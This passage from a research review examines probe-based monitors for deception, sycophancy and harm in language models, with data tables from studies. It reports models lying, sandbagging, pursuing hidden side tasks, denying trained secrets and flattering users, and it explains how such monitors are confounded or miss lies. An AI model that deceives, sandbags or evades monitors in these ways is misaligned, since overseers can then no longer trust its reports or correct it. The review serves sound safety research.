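| Denying knowledge of a hazardous task | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94, 0.95 |

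The scores in the last row are almost completely reversed. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a direct fabrication and a false denial of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. But a confound that favours the false denials, such as their resemblance to a safe refusal, would give the same score. In the third row, the scores were moderately good at one layer and reversed at a deeper one. A shift in the relative strength of two correlated concepts could easily cause this reversal, as it did with truth and negation, whereas it's hard to see how the meaning of a lie could change between two layers.

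More complex probes rarely helped, and neither did using SAE codes instead of raw activations. On Gemma 2 27B, the average AUROC across probe types differed by at most 0.04 between the two on each of the four test sets. Kantamneni and colleagues had also found no advantage for SAE probes on new kinds of text.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for the part of a probe that does transfer. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations in role-playing scenarios, reduced to their first 100 principal components. The ordinary probe reached an AUROC of 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then picked about 15 components for each test set, using that set's labels. Probes restricted to these components, with weights still learned only from role-play, reached 0.929 and 0.832.

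So the role-playing data did contain a direction that worked elsewhere, but the original probe had not learned it. The components with the largest weights in that probe transferred no better than the full set, as one would expect if they carried clues specific to role-play.

In practice nobody has labels for the deception they hope to catch, so the researchers asked a language model to describe each component from its most and least active examples and judge how well it would generalise. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on sandbagging, which closed 78% and 25% of the gap to the probes chosen with labels. Like pruning SAE atoms by their descriptions, this method can fail because a component that mixes deception with a confound may still get a good description. The experiment also covers only one small model and one training set.

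### More variety is not the same as less correlation

A probe trained on one kind of lie may learn that kind's confounds, and training on many kinds to avoid this has had mostly disappointing results. In Moustafa and colleagues' experiments, the full mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was not the best training set for any test. When Cooney used the more varied instructions from Natarajan and colleagues, median accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

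Hopkins and colleagues obtained a similar result without probes. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied. On types of lie included in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the others it stayed at 0.70 to 0.75, and combining more datasets didn't help. Surface similarity did predict transfer. A detector trained on false claims of being unable to produce text art also worked on a model that deliberately played chess badly, but one trained on lies about facts didn't work on role-play.

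A likely reason is that each new setting brings its own correlation. If lies about chess come with claims of weakness and sycophantic lies come with agreement, a detector trained on both kinds of lies learns both clues. Variety helps only if the clues vary independently of the label, which discordant examples guarantee. The disobedient true answers that improved von Klinski and colleagues' probe covered the same topics as the rest of its training data and added little other variety.

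*Telling FIBS* combines variety with this sort of balance. Its training set has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Many start with an honest or deceptive answer, followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. All four combinations occur, so an earlier lie doesn't reveal whether the final reply is a lie. The researchers also balanced the labels exactly and controlled for length and number of messages. In their tests, performance improved as the training data grew. But they also used more powerful probes, so the comparison with the unsuccessful mixtures doesn't isolate the effect of balance.

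### Probes as monitors

Cooney distinguishes a "weak hope", that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among several, from a "strong hope", that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. For the weak hope, a developer who wants to catch misbehaviour may find that a probe that responds to misbehaviour in general, not only to deception, is good enough. The confound then does harm only when it occurs without the behaviour the developer cares about, or the behaviour occurs without it.

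Probes are attractive for detecting deception because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway, so they add little computation. *Telling FIBS* describes how recent research and production systems have adapted them. Some combine scores over windows of text, partly to cope with very long inputs. Others join activations from several layers and score the text as it streams. These changes affect which parts of the text and which layers a probe uses, but they add nothing that would help it distinguish deception from a confound.

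The scoring method in *Telling FIBS* targets confounds. The researchers ask the model a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and insert "No" and "Yes" as alternative replies. The monitor's score is the difference between the probe's scores for the two replies. If each probe score is the sum of a term for falsehood and a term for the context, such as its topic or a suspicious tone, the context term is the same for both replies and cancels. A confound changes the monitor's score only if it affects "No" and "Yes" differently.

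The researchers tested this on software agents that had a legitimate task and, in some runs, a hidden second one. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of environments and 0.980 on another. The strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions scored 0.977 and 0.976 and cost far more to run.

Steps that an agent takes before starting on the hidden task count as honest, even though the instruction is already in its prompt. This is an especially useful control because a probe that merely detected the instruction would raise false alarms on those steps, though it would still be correct on every run without a hidden task. The text monitors could not see the system prompt. If the probes read activations computed with it, that extra information could account for part of their narrow lead. The wording of the question also mattered. In the second set of environments, the researchers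 had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" because broader questions caused false positives in long runs.

### Who can label the discordant examples?

All these remedies assume that someone can tell which examples are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody can yet do this reliably for *strategic deception*, the most dangerous kind. A system deceives strategically when it systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. Labeling an example this way means making a claim about the model's beliefs and goals, which may not be clear from its text alone.

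They first distinguish planned deception from reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without any beliefs about what they think. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be doing much the same. To find out, a researcher has to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour changes as it would if it were planned.

Role-play also makes it uncertain whether a response should be labelled deceptive. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but included stage directions about its posture and steady voice. Under MASK, this counts as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues suspect that the model was writing fiction. When they asked Gemini who would send such prompts, it often answered that an AI safety researcher would. This is only suggestive, because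 the question itself may have made the artificiality obvious. Whether MASK labels such responses correctly matters outside research because xAI uses the benchmark in its risk management framework.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a prompt said that Gemini was Qwen, a rival model, the researchers found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. Gemini may therefore not be lying when it says "I am Qwen".

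These doubts mostly concern the examples a probe most needs. A model that deceives outside any role and without instruction would be an ideal discordant example, and so would a role-playing model that has no wish to deceive. At a correlation of 0.9, only 50 of 1,000 answers are discordant. Suppose labellers get just 2% of all answers wrong, always by following the confound, with ten errors in each discordant cell. Only 30 answers are then labelled as discordant, the correlation in the labels rises to 0.94, and the 20 mislabelled answers train the probe to follow the confound.

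Actual error rates are probably higher. Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of their labels after GPT-5 reviewed them with full information. Gupta and colleagues audited the DeceptionBench benchmark and found that in 27 of its 150 scenarios, at least one version left out the fact the model was supposed to hide. In one prompt, the model is asked to show tax officials a certificate for a charitable donation but isn't told that the donation never took place.

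Bad labels may also explain some transfer failures. In an early version of the harmful-purpose questions in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, the user says a correct answer will help build a bioweapon and demands a single letter. Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then openly explained that it was trying to disrupt the plan. The questions have since been revised, but this test set has the lowest ceiling, 0.75 to 0.82, as one would expect if some labels were still wrong.

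### Deceiving with the truth

Smith and colleagues consider detecting *knowing falsehoods*, statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its motive, and *Telling FIBS* adopts this target. Knowing falsehoods are easier to label than deception because a researcher doesn't have to establish intent, though it can still be unclear whether the model is role-playing or its beliefs have changed.

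But some deception involves no falsehood. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) describes a court case in which a lawyer asked a Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one in Zurich, which was true but hid the fact that he had had accounts there himself.

Berger gave three small models 97 questions, each with a choice of an honest answer, a false one, and one that was true but misleading. For a question about a hippopotamus's diet, for example, the misleading answer was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. After seeing two examples, Gemma 2 9B picked the misleading answer 74 times, Llama 3.1 8B 67 times, and Mistral 7B 22 times.

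Berger then trained truth probes, some on isolated statements and some on statements that answered a question. The table shows how often each probe classified an answer as deceptive.

| Model | Training | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama | Dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma | Statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma | Dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |
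| Mistral | Statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral | Dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% |

Berger suggests that the dialogue probes may detect deceptiveness as well as falsehood. But many of the misleading replies, like the one about predators, don't answer the question. A probe that detected evasive or irrelevant replies would show the same improvement, and the experiment has no honest but irrelevant replies to rule this out.

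Follow-up questions are a partial reply to Berger. If a model has misled someone with a true statement, "No" is a false answer to "Did you mislead me?", and a falsehood detector could catch that answer. Smith and colleagues propose this kind of questioning, and *Telling FIBS* inserts the "No" so that the model can't evade the question with another misleading truth. The method still works only if someone asks about the right thing and the model represents its earlier answer as misleading.

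### Models trained to have something to hide

Researchers can also try to create the missing examples with *model organisms*, models trained to have a particular flaw. If researchers train a secret into a model, they should know when the model is lying about it.

Cooney examined seven existing families of models that were supposed to be hiding their beliefs, and found little evidence that most of them held those beliefs. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might just have learned to say it automatically. Cooney therefore built 13 new ones from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Each mentions its secret in its written reasoning but denies it in its answers. For example, one set believes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender.

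Reasoning text is weak evidence of a belief if the training data contained the same reasoning, so Cooney also checked whether the secret affected unrelated tasks. For example, a model translating "I went to the bakery" into French has to choose between the masculine "allé" and the feminine "allée". On such tasks, the newer Qwen models behaved as if they held the trained belief about gender 78% of the time, and the older ones did so 60% of the time.

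The table compares three detectors on these models and on ordinary models prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers correctly labeled honest. The third detector uses only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after unrelated questions, not activations.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
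|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instruction-pair probe looks useless by accuracy but not by AUROC. Its threshold was set on ordinary chat and evidently didn't suit the new models, so part of the drop is a calibration failure. Training doesn't fully explain the rest, because this probe also did badly when a model was prompted, not trained, to keep the gender secret. The "Did you lie?" probe still reached 0.85 with the prompted model, so fine-tuning probably explains its decline.

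Results on prompted lying had been much more encouraging. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all the detectors worked better on more capable models. In that dataset, however, the lies followed prompts that encouraged lying, and the honest answers followed prompts that encouraged honesty. The detectors may therefore have improved because better models represent their instructions more clearly.

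Smith and colleagues had foreseen the difficulty with model organisms, which is that fine-tuning shapes what a model does, but checking that it has also instilled a belief takes the same tests as for any other model. Cooney accepts that the problem is circular, because researchers must detect a lie before they can prove that a model is lying. They can therefore test only on lies that show up in at least one setting. A language model that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on these models, but the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the secret, which excluded any model that kept its plans out of its written reasoning.

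*Telling FIBS* reports much better results in the same kind of setting. Two trained models, only one of which has a hidden goal, deny having it in identical words, with their reasoning removed. The most powerful probe separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms. It was trained mainly on lies that contradict something earlier in the conversation, so it transferred substantially to this setting.

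Since the transcripts match, no confound in the text can explain the result. But only one of the models was trained on that goal, so a probe that detected familiarity with the goal would separate the two denials just as well as a lie detector. An honest admission of the goal would be the discordant example. The goal is just as familiar to a model that truthfully admits having it, so a lie detector should score the admission low and a familiarity detector should score it high.

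## Separating sycophancy from agreement, and harm from refusal

Discordant examples are easier to find for some other safety concepts than for deception. A model is *sycophantic* when it agrees with or flatters a user at the expense of accuracy, so agreeing with a true statement is not sycophantic. For harm and refusal, the discordant examples are harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. Several groups have collected such examples and steered models with the directions they found.

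### Agreeing with true and false claims

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used arithmetic problems and simple facts. In each prompt the user states an answer, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and asks for the model's own. The researchers labelled the replies with this grid:

| | Model's answer is correct | Model's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Agrees with the user** | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
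| **Disagrees with the user** | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so ignorance can't explain a wrong answer. They also added praise of the user to some replies, whether or not the user was right. For each behaviour, they computed a difference of means between examples that showed it and all others.

In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3 30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, and from layer 30 the directions became somewhat more similar again. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both, with cosines below 0.2.

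Two ordinary concepts are enough to produce these numbers. Suppose the model encodes agreement along a and the correctness of the answer along k, that a and k are perpendicular, and that the four cells of the grid are equally common. Sycophantic agreement has a value of 1 for agreement and 0 for correctness, while the other three cells average 1/3 and 2/3. The difference of means is then proportional to a − k. For genuine agreement it is proportional to a + k. The cosine between the two is

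(|a|² − |k|²) / (|a|² + |k|²).

A cosine of 0.99 means that the correctness vector k is only about 7% as long as the agreement vector a, so the early layers encode agreement but barely encode correctness. At a cosine of 0.07, k is about 93% as long as a. The low cosine is therefore good evidence that the later layers distinguish the two kinds of agreement, but it can occur without a separate concept of sycophancy.

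### What the steering results add

Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered three models along each direction. The table gives, in percentage points, the average change in the target behaviour across layers, followed by the largest change in either of the other two behaviours.

| Direction | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6, 1.0 | 10.4, 1.5 | 7.1, 0.6 |
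| Genuine agreement | 8.7, 0.4 | 4.1, 0.2 | 7.6, 2.2 |
| Praise | 9.3, 0.4 | 3.9, 0.0 | 38.8, 7.9 |

These effects look much more selective than the steering of tense and sentiment in Mueller and colleagues' experiments, partly because of the experimental design. Because of the filter on questions, the unsteered model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. When the researchers steered sycophantic agreement upwards, genuine agreement was already at its maximum, and when they steered genuine agreement downwards, sycophantic agreement was already near zero. Steering a single direction for agreement in general would therefore have looked selective in both tests.

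Their test on misconceptions from the TruthfulQA benchmark is more informative. Without steering, the model agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its outputs. Steering with the sycophantic-agreement direction changed its target behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed the other behaviours. For the genuine-agreement direction, the ratio was 2.9. When a user kept pressing a false belief for up to five turns, steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine-agreement direction. The two directions differed less on a count of how often the model changed its position (0.14 and 0.10, respectively).

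The two-concept account also predicts selective steering. Adding a − k pushes the model towards agreeing and towards being wrong. When the user's claim is false, both effects make the model more likely to agree with it. When the claim is true, they oppose each other and nearly cancel if a and k are about equally long. The experiments therefore support the conclusion that a researcher can change how often a model endorses false claims without much effect on true ones, but they don't show that sycophancy has its own mechanism.

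### The same push with different results

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) steered Llama 3 8B with a direction for agreement in general. The prompt told the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation and asked whether it agreed with the user's view. Each of the 25 topics had two opposite versions, such as "Cats are better than dogs" and the reverse. Buchan called a topic sycophantic if the model agreed with each version more than 60% of the time. Seven topics met this threshold, and six of those were matters of opinion. On well-established facts, such as the shape of the Earth, the model mostly agreed with the true version and almost never with the false one.

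The steering direction was the average layer 8 activation before disagreement minus the average before agreement. Adding it cut agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%, from a baseline of 93%. Agreement with true statements fell by only 14%, from a baseline of 96%. In a check on some of the items, a random direction produced a gap of 7 points between the two groups, compared with 75 for the steering direction.

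The geometry doesn't explain this gap. Activations for the two kinds of agreement occupied largely different subspaces, but the steering direction overlapped almost equally with both (a ratio of 0.90 to 0.97). Buchan infers that a distinction can be readable from activations without being "writable" by adding a direction, and suspects that the difference arises while the model generates its reply.

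Equal overlap is consistent with Vennemeyer and colleagues' result. In their setting, labels for agreement alone would give the direction a, which is equally close to a + k and a − k. To target one kind of agreement, a researcher also has to label whether the claim is true, and the labels for Buchan's direction didn't include this.

The unequal effects may come from differences in the model's confidence. Buchan rules out unequal baselines because 93% and 96% are so close, but a small difference between percentages near 100 can be a large difference in odds. A fall from 93% to about 10% is a shift of 4.8 in log-odds. For a statement the model accepts with odds of 1,000 to 1, the same shift would lower agreement from 99.9% to 89%. Twenty samples per statement can't distinguish 99.9% from 99%, so a uniform shift against agreement could have produced both results.

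The prompt also affected the results. Without the friendly role, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell to 5% before any steering. Under that neutral prompt, half the steering strength cut agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%, compared with a drop of 3% under the casual prompt. A test that used only false factual claims would not have revealed this damage, because the model rejected those claims anyway.

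### Adding a direction and taking it away

Besides adding a direction, researchers can remove it to test whether the model needs it, and the two tests can disagree.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, gave Gemma 2 9B 948 situations involving social pressure, each under several system prompts. Three prompts each described a persona with a different motive for agreeing, which was warmth, winning approval or avoiding conflict, and another prompt was neutral. From layer 14 onwards, linear probes distinguished the three motives perfectly, while an AI judge reading only the replies identified the condition 58% of the time. However, the probes may only have detected the prompts. Probes still reached 96.7% when the situations alone supplied the pressure, but then the type of situation could be enough to predict the label.

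The researchers took the average shift that each persona caused, reduced it to eight dimensions and added it to neutral runs. This reproduced 98% of the behavioural change for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing the same dimensions from runs with a persona had less than 7% of the effect of erasing the layer's whole activation.

Successful injection shows that pushing activations along these dimensions can produce the behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on them. Jain and colleagues attribute the failed removal to redundancy, with the model carrying the same information elsewhere. But they scored injection on complete replies, and removal on next-token prediction after changing one token's activation at one layer. Later layers could still get the persona from the system prompt. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of removing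 the dimensions at every token and layer.

The evidence for three separate modes is also incomplete. The modes share a dominant direction, and the researchers haven't yet tried to steer the model from one mode into another.

### Before and after the model gives in

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, September 2026) describes a failed search for a capitulation direction. Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B answered trivia questions, then received an objection such as "Are you sure?" The models replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 42% and 43% of cases, respectively. The researchers recorded the activation just before the second answer and compared cases where the model gave in with cases where it held firm on the same question, so the topic couldn't reveal whether the model would give in.

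On questions left out of the calculation, the best AUROCs for Aamir and Bin Adil's directions in the full experiments were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama. They had required 0.70 before attempting any steering, so they did not attempt it. AUROCs were higher on the examples used to compute the directions, at 0.81 in a pilot with Qwen and 0.71 in the full Llama experiment. The pilot had 52 examples in 1,536 dimensions, where a difference of means can separate almost any labels. The same procedure detected whether a prompt contained an objection with an AUROC of 1.000, so it was able to find a strong direction.

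By contrast, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, report a probe accuracy of 99.6% in Gemma 3 4B. Timing may explain part of the difference. Their labelled examples include the model's second answer, and Vennemeyer and colleagues also read activations at the end of a reply. Recognising that a model has just given in is easier than predicting that it will. Aamir and Bin Adil's result also covers only very small models and one token position, so it doesn't rule out a predictive direction in larger models or at other positions.

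High probe accuracy didn't lead to good steering in Genadi and colleagues' experiments. The table shows accuracy after the user's challenge. *Attention heads* are the components of a model that move information between tokens.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| Prompt to stay truthful | 48.1% | 48.2% |
| Steering the layer's activation | 46.9% | 39.0% |
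| Steering selected attention heads | 53.6% | 49.3% |

The researchers conclude that steering a few attention heads gives the best control. The weak result for whole layers may be partly because they steered with probe weights instead of a difference of means. On Llama, a plain instruction did almost as well as the best steering.

### Training a model not to give in

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, use a different discordant pair, in which a model either abandons a correct answer because the user objects or corrects a wrong one because the user supplies evidence. If training contains only the first kind of case, the rules "don't yield to pressure" and "never change your answer" fit the data equally well.

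The researchers trained four models on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Training Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking dataset made it give in 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected itself in response to evidence about 50 points less often. In three of the models, the training reduced yielding on all four datasets, but it harmed updating on three of the four datasets in each of those models. On questions about obscure people and works, however, Llama 3.1 gave in 42 points less often and updated about 10 points more often. The fourth model, Qwen3 8B, rarely gave in before training but gave in more often afterwards on every dataset.

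Adding examples of justified updating helped the first three models, which then had trade-offs on one or two of the four datasets instead of three. Ma and colleagues also found that the steering directions for yielding and updating were positively aligned and that the two behaviours used many of the same components. Some overlap is expected because both involve changing an answer. Making the steering directions perpendicular gave modest improvements that varied by model.

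### Harm without refusal, refusal without harm

Harm and refusal usually coincide in chat models, and a common method for finding a refusal direction does not separate them. For example, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes a "refusal direction" by subtracting the average activation for 450 harmless prompts from the average for 450 harmful ones. Because the prompts are grouped by harmfulness, the result could just as well be called a harm direction.

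Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested the two discordant cases. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the instruction. At each position, they located the centres of two groups, refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones, and checked which group the discordant requests resembled more.

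| Request | Closer group at the end of the instruction | Closer group at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The activations therefore tended to group by harm at the first position and by refusal at the second. This grouping is stronger evidence that harm and refusal are represented separately than the low cosine between their directions (about 0.1 in Llama 2), because the two directions come from different token positions and might be nearly perpendicular for that reason alone.

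Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests. If a model refuses requests because it represents them as harmful, raising its estimate of harm should cause refusals, so this result isn't a sign that the harm direction is poorly selective. When one concept causes another, researchers can't expect steering to change the first without changing the second.

Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which harm and refusal lead to opposite answers. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a harmless request, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

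Zhao and colleagues also conclude that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm intact, which is harder to establish. Their slides describe the same test on harmful requests, where adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". If the direction produces "No" in both cases, the answer no longer shows whether the model judges the request harmful.

The distinction can help detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal largely in place. On Qwen2, a detector based on the harm signal correctly classified 75% of jailbreak prompts that used persuasion, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. But Zhao and colleagues add that harm directions may vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. A detector built on one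 category may miss another. *HARC* (2026) instead fine-tunes models to couple the two directions, so that a jailbreak can't easily suppress refusal alone. If the coupling succeeds, examples in which harm and refusal don't coincide will become rarer, and the two concepts will be harder to tell apart.

### Probes that recognise the wording of an attack

Many proposed safety filters use probes to flag malicious prompts. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025; published at ACL 2026) reports probe accuracies above 98% when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. A word-counting classifier with no access to activations scored between 84% and 100% on the same task, so high accuracy on it doesn't require understanding harm.

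The probes performed poorly on new datasets. Those trained on one set of malicious prompts detected only 10.5 to 30.5% of the prompts in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and those trained on another set detected 0 to 7.5%.

To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers asked GPT-4o to "clean" malicious prompts by replacing the harmful words while keeping the structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts. The table gives accuracies for prompts from AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests.

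| Model | Original, called malicious | Cleaned, called benign | Cleaned and paraphrased, called benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The cleaned prompts belong to the discordant cell, where harmless requests have the form of harmful ones, and the probes flagged most of them. The probes also flagged 40 to 80% of safe questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to typical phrasing and trigger words.

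The paraphrasing result needs one more control, because a probe that called every paraphrased prompt benign would also score close to 100%. The researchers would have to paraphrase harmful prompts in the same way and check that the probe still flags them. The paper also reports accuracy at a fixed threshold, so it doesn't show whether the probes still scored original prompts higher than their cleaned versions.

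*The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* studies attacks on AI agents and directly compares malicious banners with banners of scrambled, meaningless text. When the probe had to distinguish attacked pages from clean ones, it could respond as strongly to a scrambled banner as to a malicious one, and it couldn't reliably tell the two banners apart.

When Wang and colleagues asked the models whether prompts were safe, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. So the models could recognise harm, but the probes had not learned to detect it. The researchers got similar results with three layers and several types of classifier. They mainly probed the last token of the prompt and did not compare token positions, although Zhao and colleagues found the position to be decisive. But refusal can't be the whole explanation, because probes did about as badly on base models, which have had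 no safety training.

### Several traits at once

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced *persona vectors*, directions for character traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) describes them as tools for monitoring a trait and changing how strongly a model shows it, then tests role vectors that were not built to target sycophancy. It reports that vectors for doubtful or critical roles produced 68 to 98% as large a reduction in sycophancy as a direction built for that purpose, and that the model stayed accurate when the user was right. These vectors were largely independent of the sycophancy direction geometrically, so two directions can be nearly perpendicular and still affect the same behaviour.

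In other cases the angle helps predict the side effects of steering. Buchan cites a study by Li and colleagues (2026) in which steering for apparently unrelated traits, including sycophancy, changed how often jailbreaks succeeded. The cosine between each steering vector and the refusal direction predicted the size of the change.

A trait label can also cover a mixture of behaviors that changes during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) divides evil into four kinds, including sadism and harm justified by ideals. Sadism became more common early in the development of the evil persona, while indirect forms of sycophancy declined throughout pretraining. An "evil" vector taken at one stage of training may therefore represent a somewhat different concept from one taken later.

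*SteeringSafety* (2025) measured the side effects of steering across a range of safety behaviours. Steering refusal changed many of the other behaviours. Successful steering against hallucination usually had few side effects, but steering against one type of hallucination caused large changes in implicit bias and political views in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The side effects depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour, so a result for one model does not reliably predict the result for another. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that patterns associated with related behaviours, such as overclaiming and speculation, helped distinguish cases where steering was useful from cases where it did damage.

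*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) comes closest to a joint study of deception and sycophancy. Pandey ranked the attention heads of twelve models by how strongly they responded to sycophancy and to factual lying. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same for both. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

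The overlap between sycophancy and lying heads is less surprising given how Pandey defines the two contrasts. The "sycophancy" contrast compares prompts in which the user states a false belief with prompts in which the belief is true, regardless of the model's response. The "lying" contrast compares false statements with true ones. Both vary the truth of a claim, so heads that detect falsehood should rank highly in both. When Pandey replaced the lying contrast with a task that didn't involve judging correctness, the overlap in Gemma fell from 13 of 15 heads to 5. The comparison with instructed lying, where the prompts differ in whether they instruct the model to lie, is less circular. It showed an overlap of 25 to 74% in seven models.

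Agreement on matters of opinion involved many of the same attention heads as agreement with false claims of fact, but the heads wrote along a nearly perpendicular direction, with a cosine below 0.14. Results about opinions, such as most of Buchan's, may therefore not apply to false claims of fact.

Pandey also trained two models to be less sycophantic. Sycophancy fell by 93% in Mistral 7B and 46% in Gemma 2 2B, but probes for falsehood transferred between the two tasks about as well as before. The models still detected errors after training but responded to them differently. A monitor that reads this signal can flag a user's false claim, but it can't show whether the model is about to endorse it.

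No study appears to have varied deception, sycophancy and harm independently in one experiment. Such an experiment would need all eight combinations, including a harmless lie that contradicts the user and an honest, flattering reply that helps with something dangerous. Ordinary data would contain very few examples like these two. If each concept were present in half the examples and every pair had a correlation of 0.9, all three would be present or absent together in 925 of 1,000 examples, and deception would differ from both of the others in only 25.
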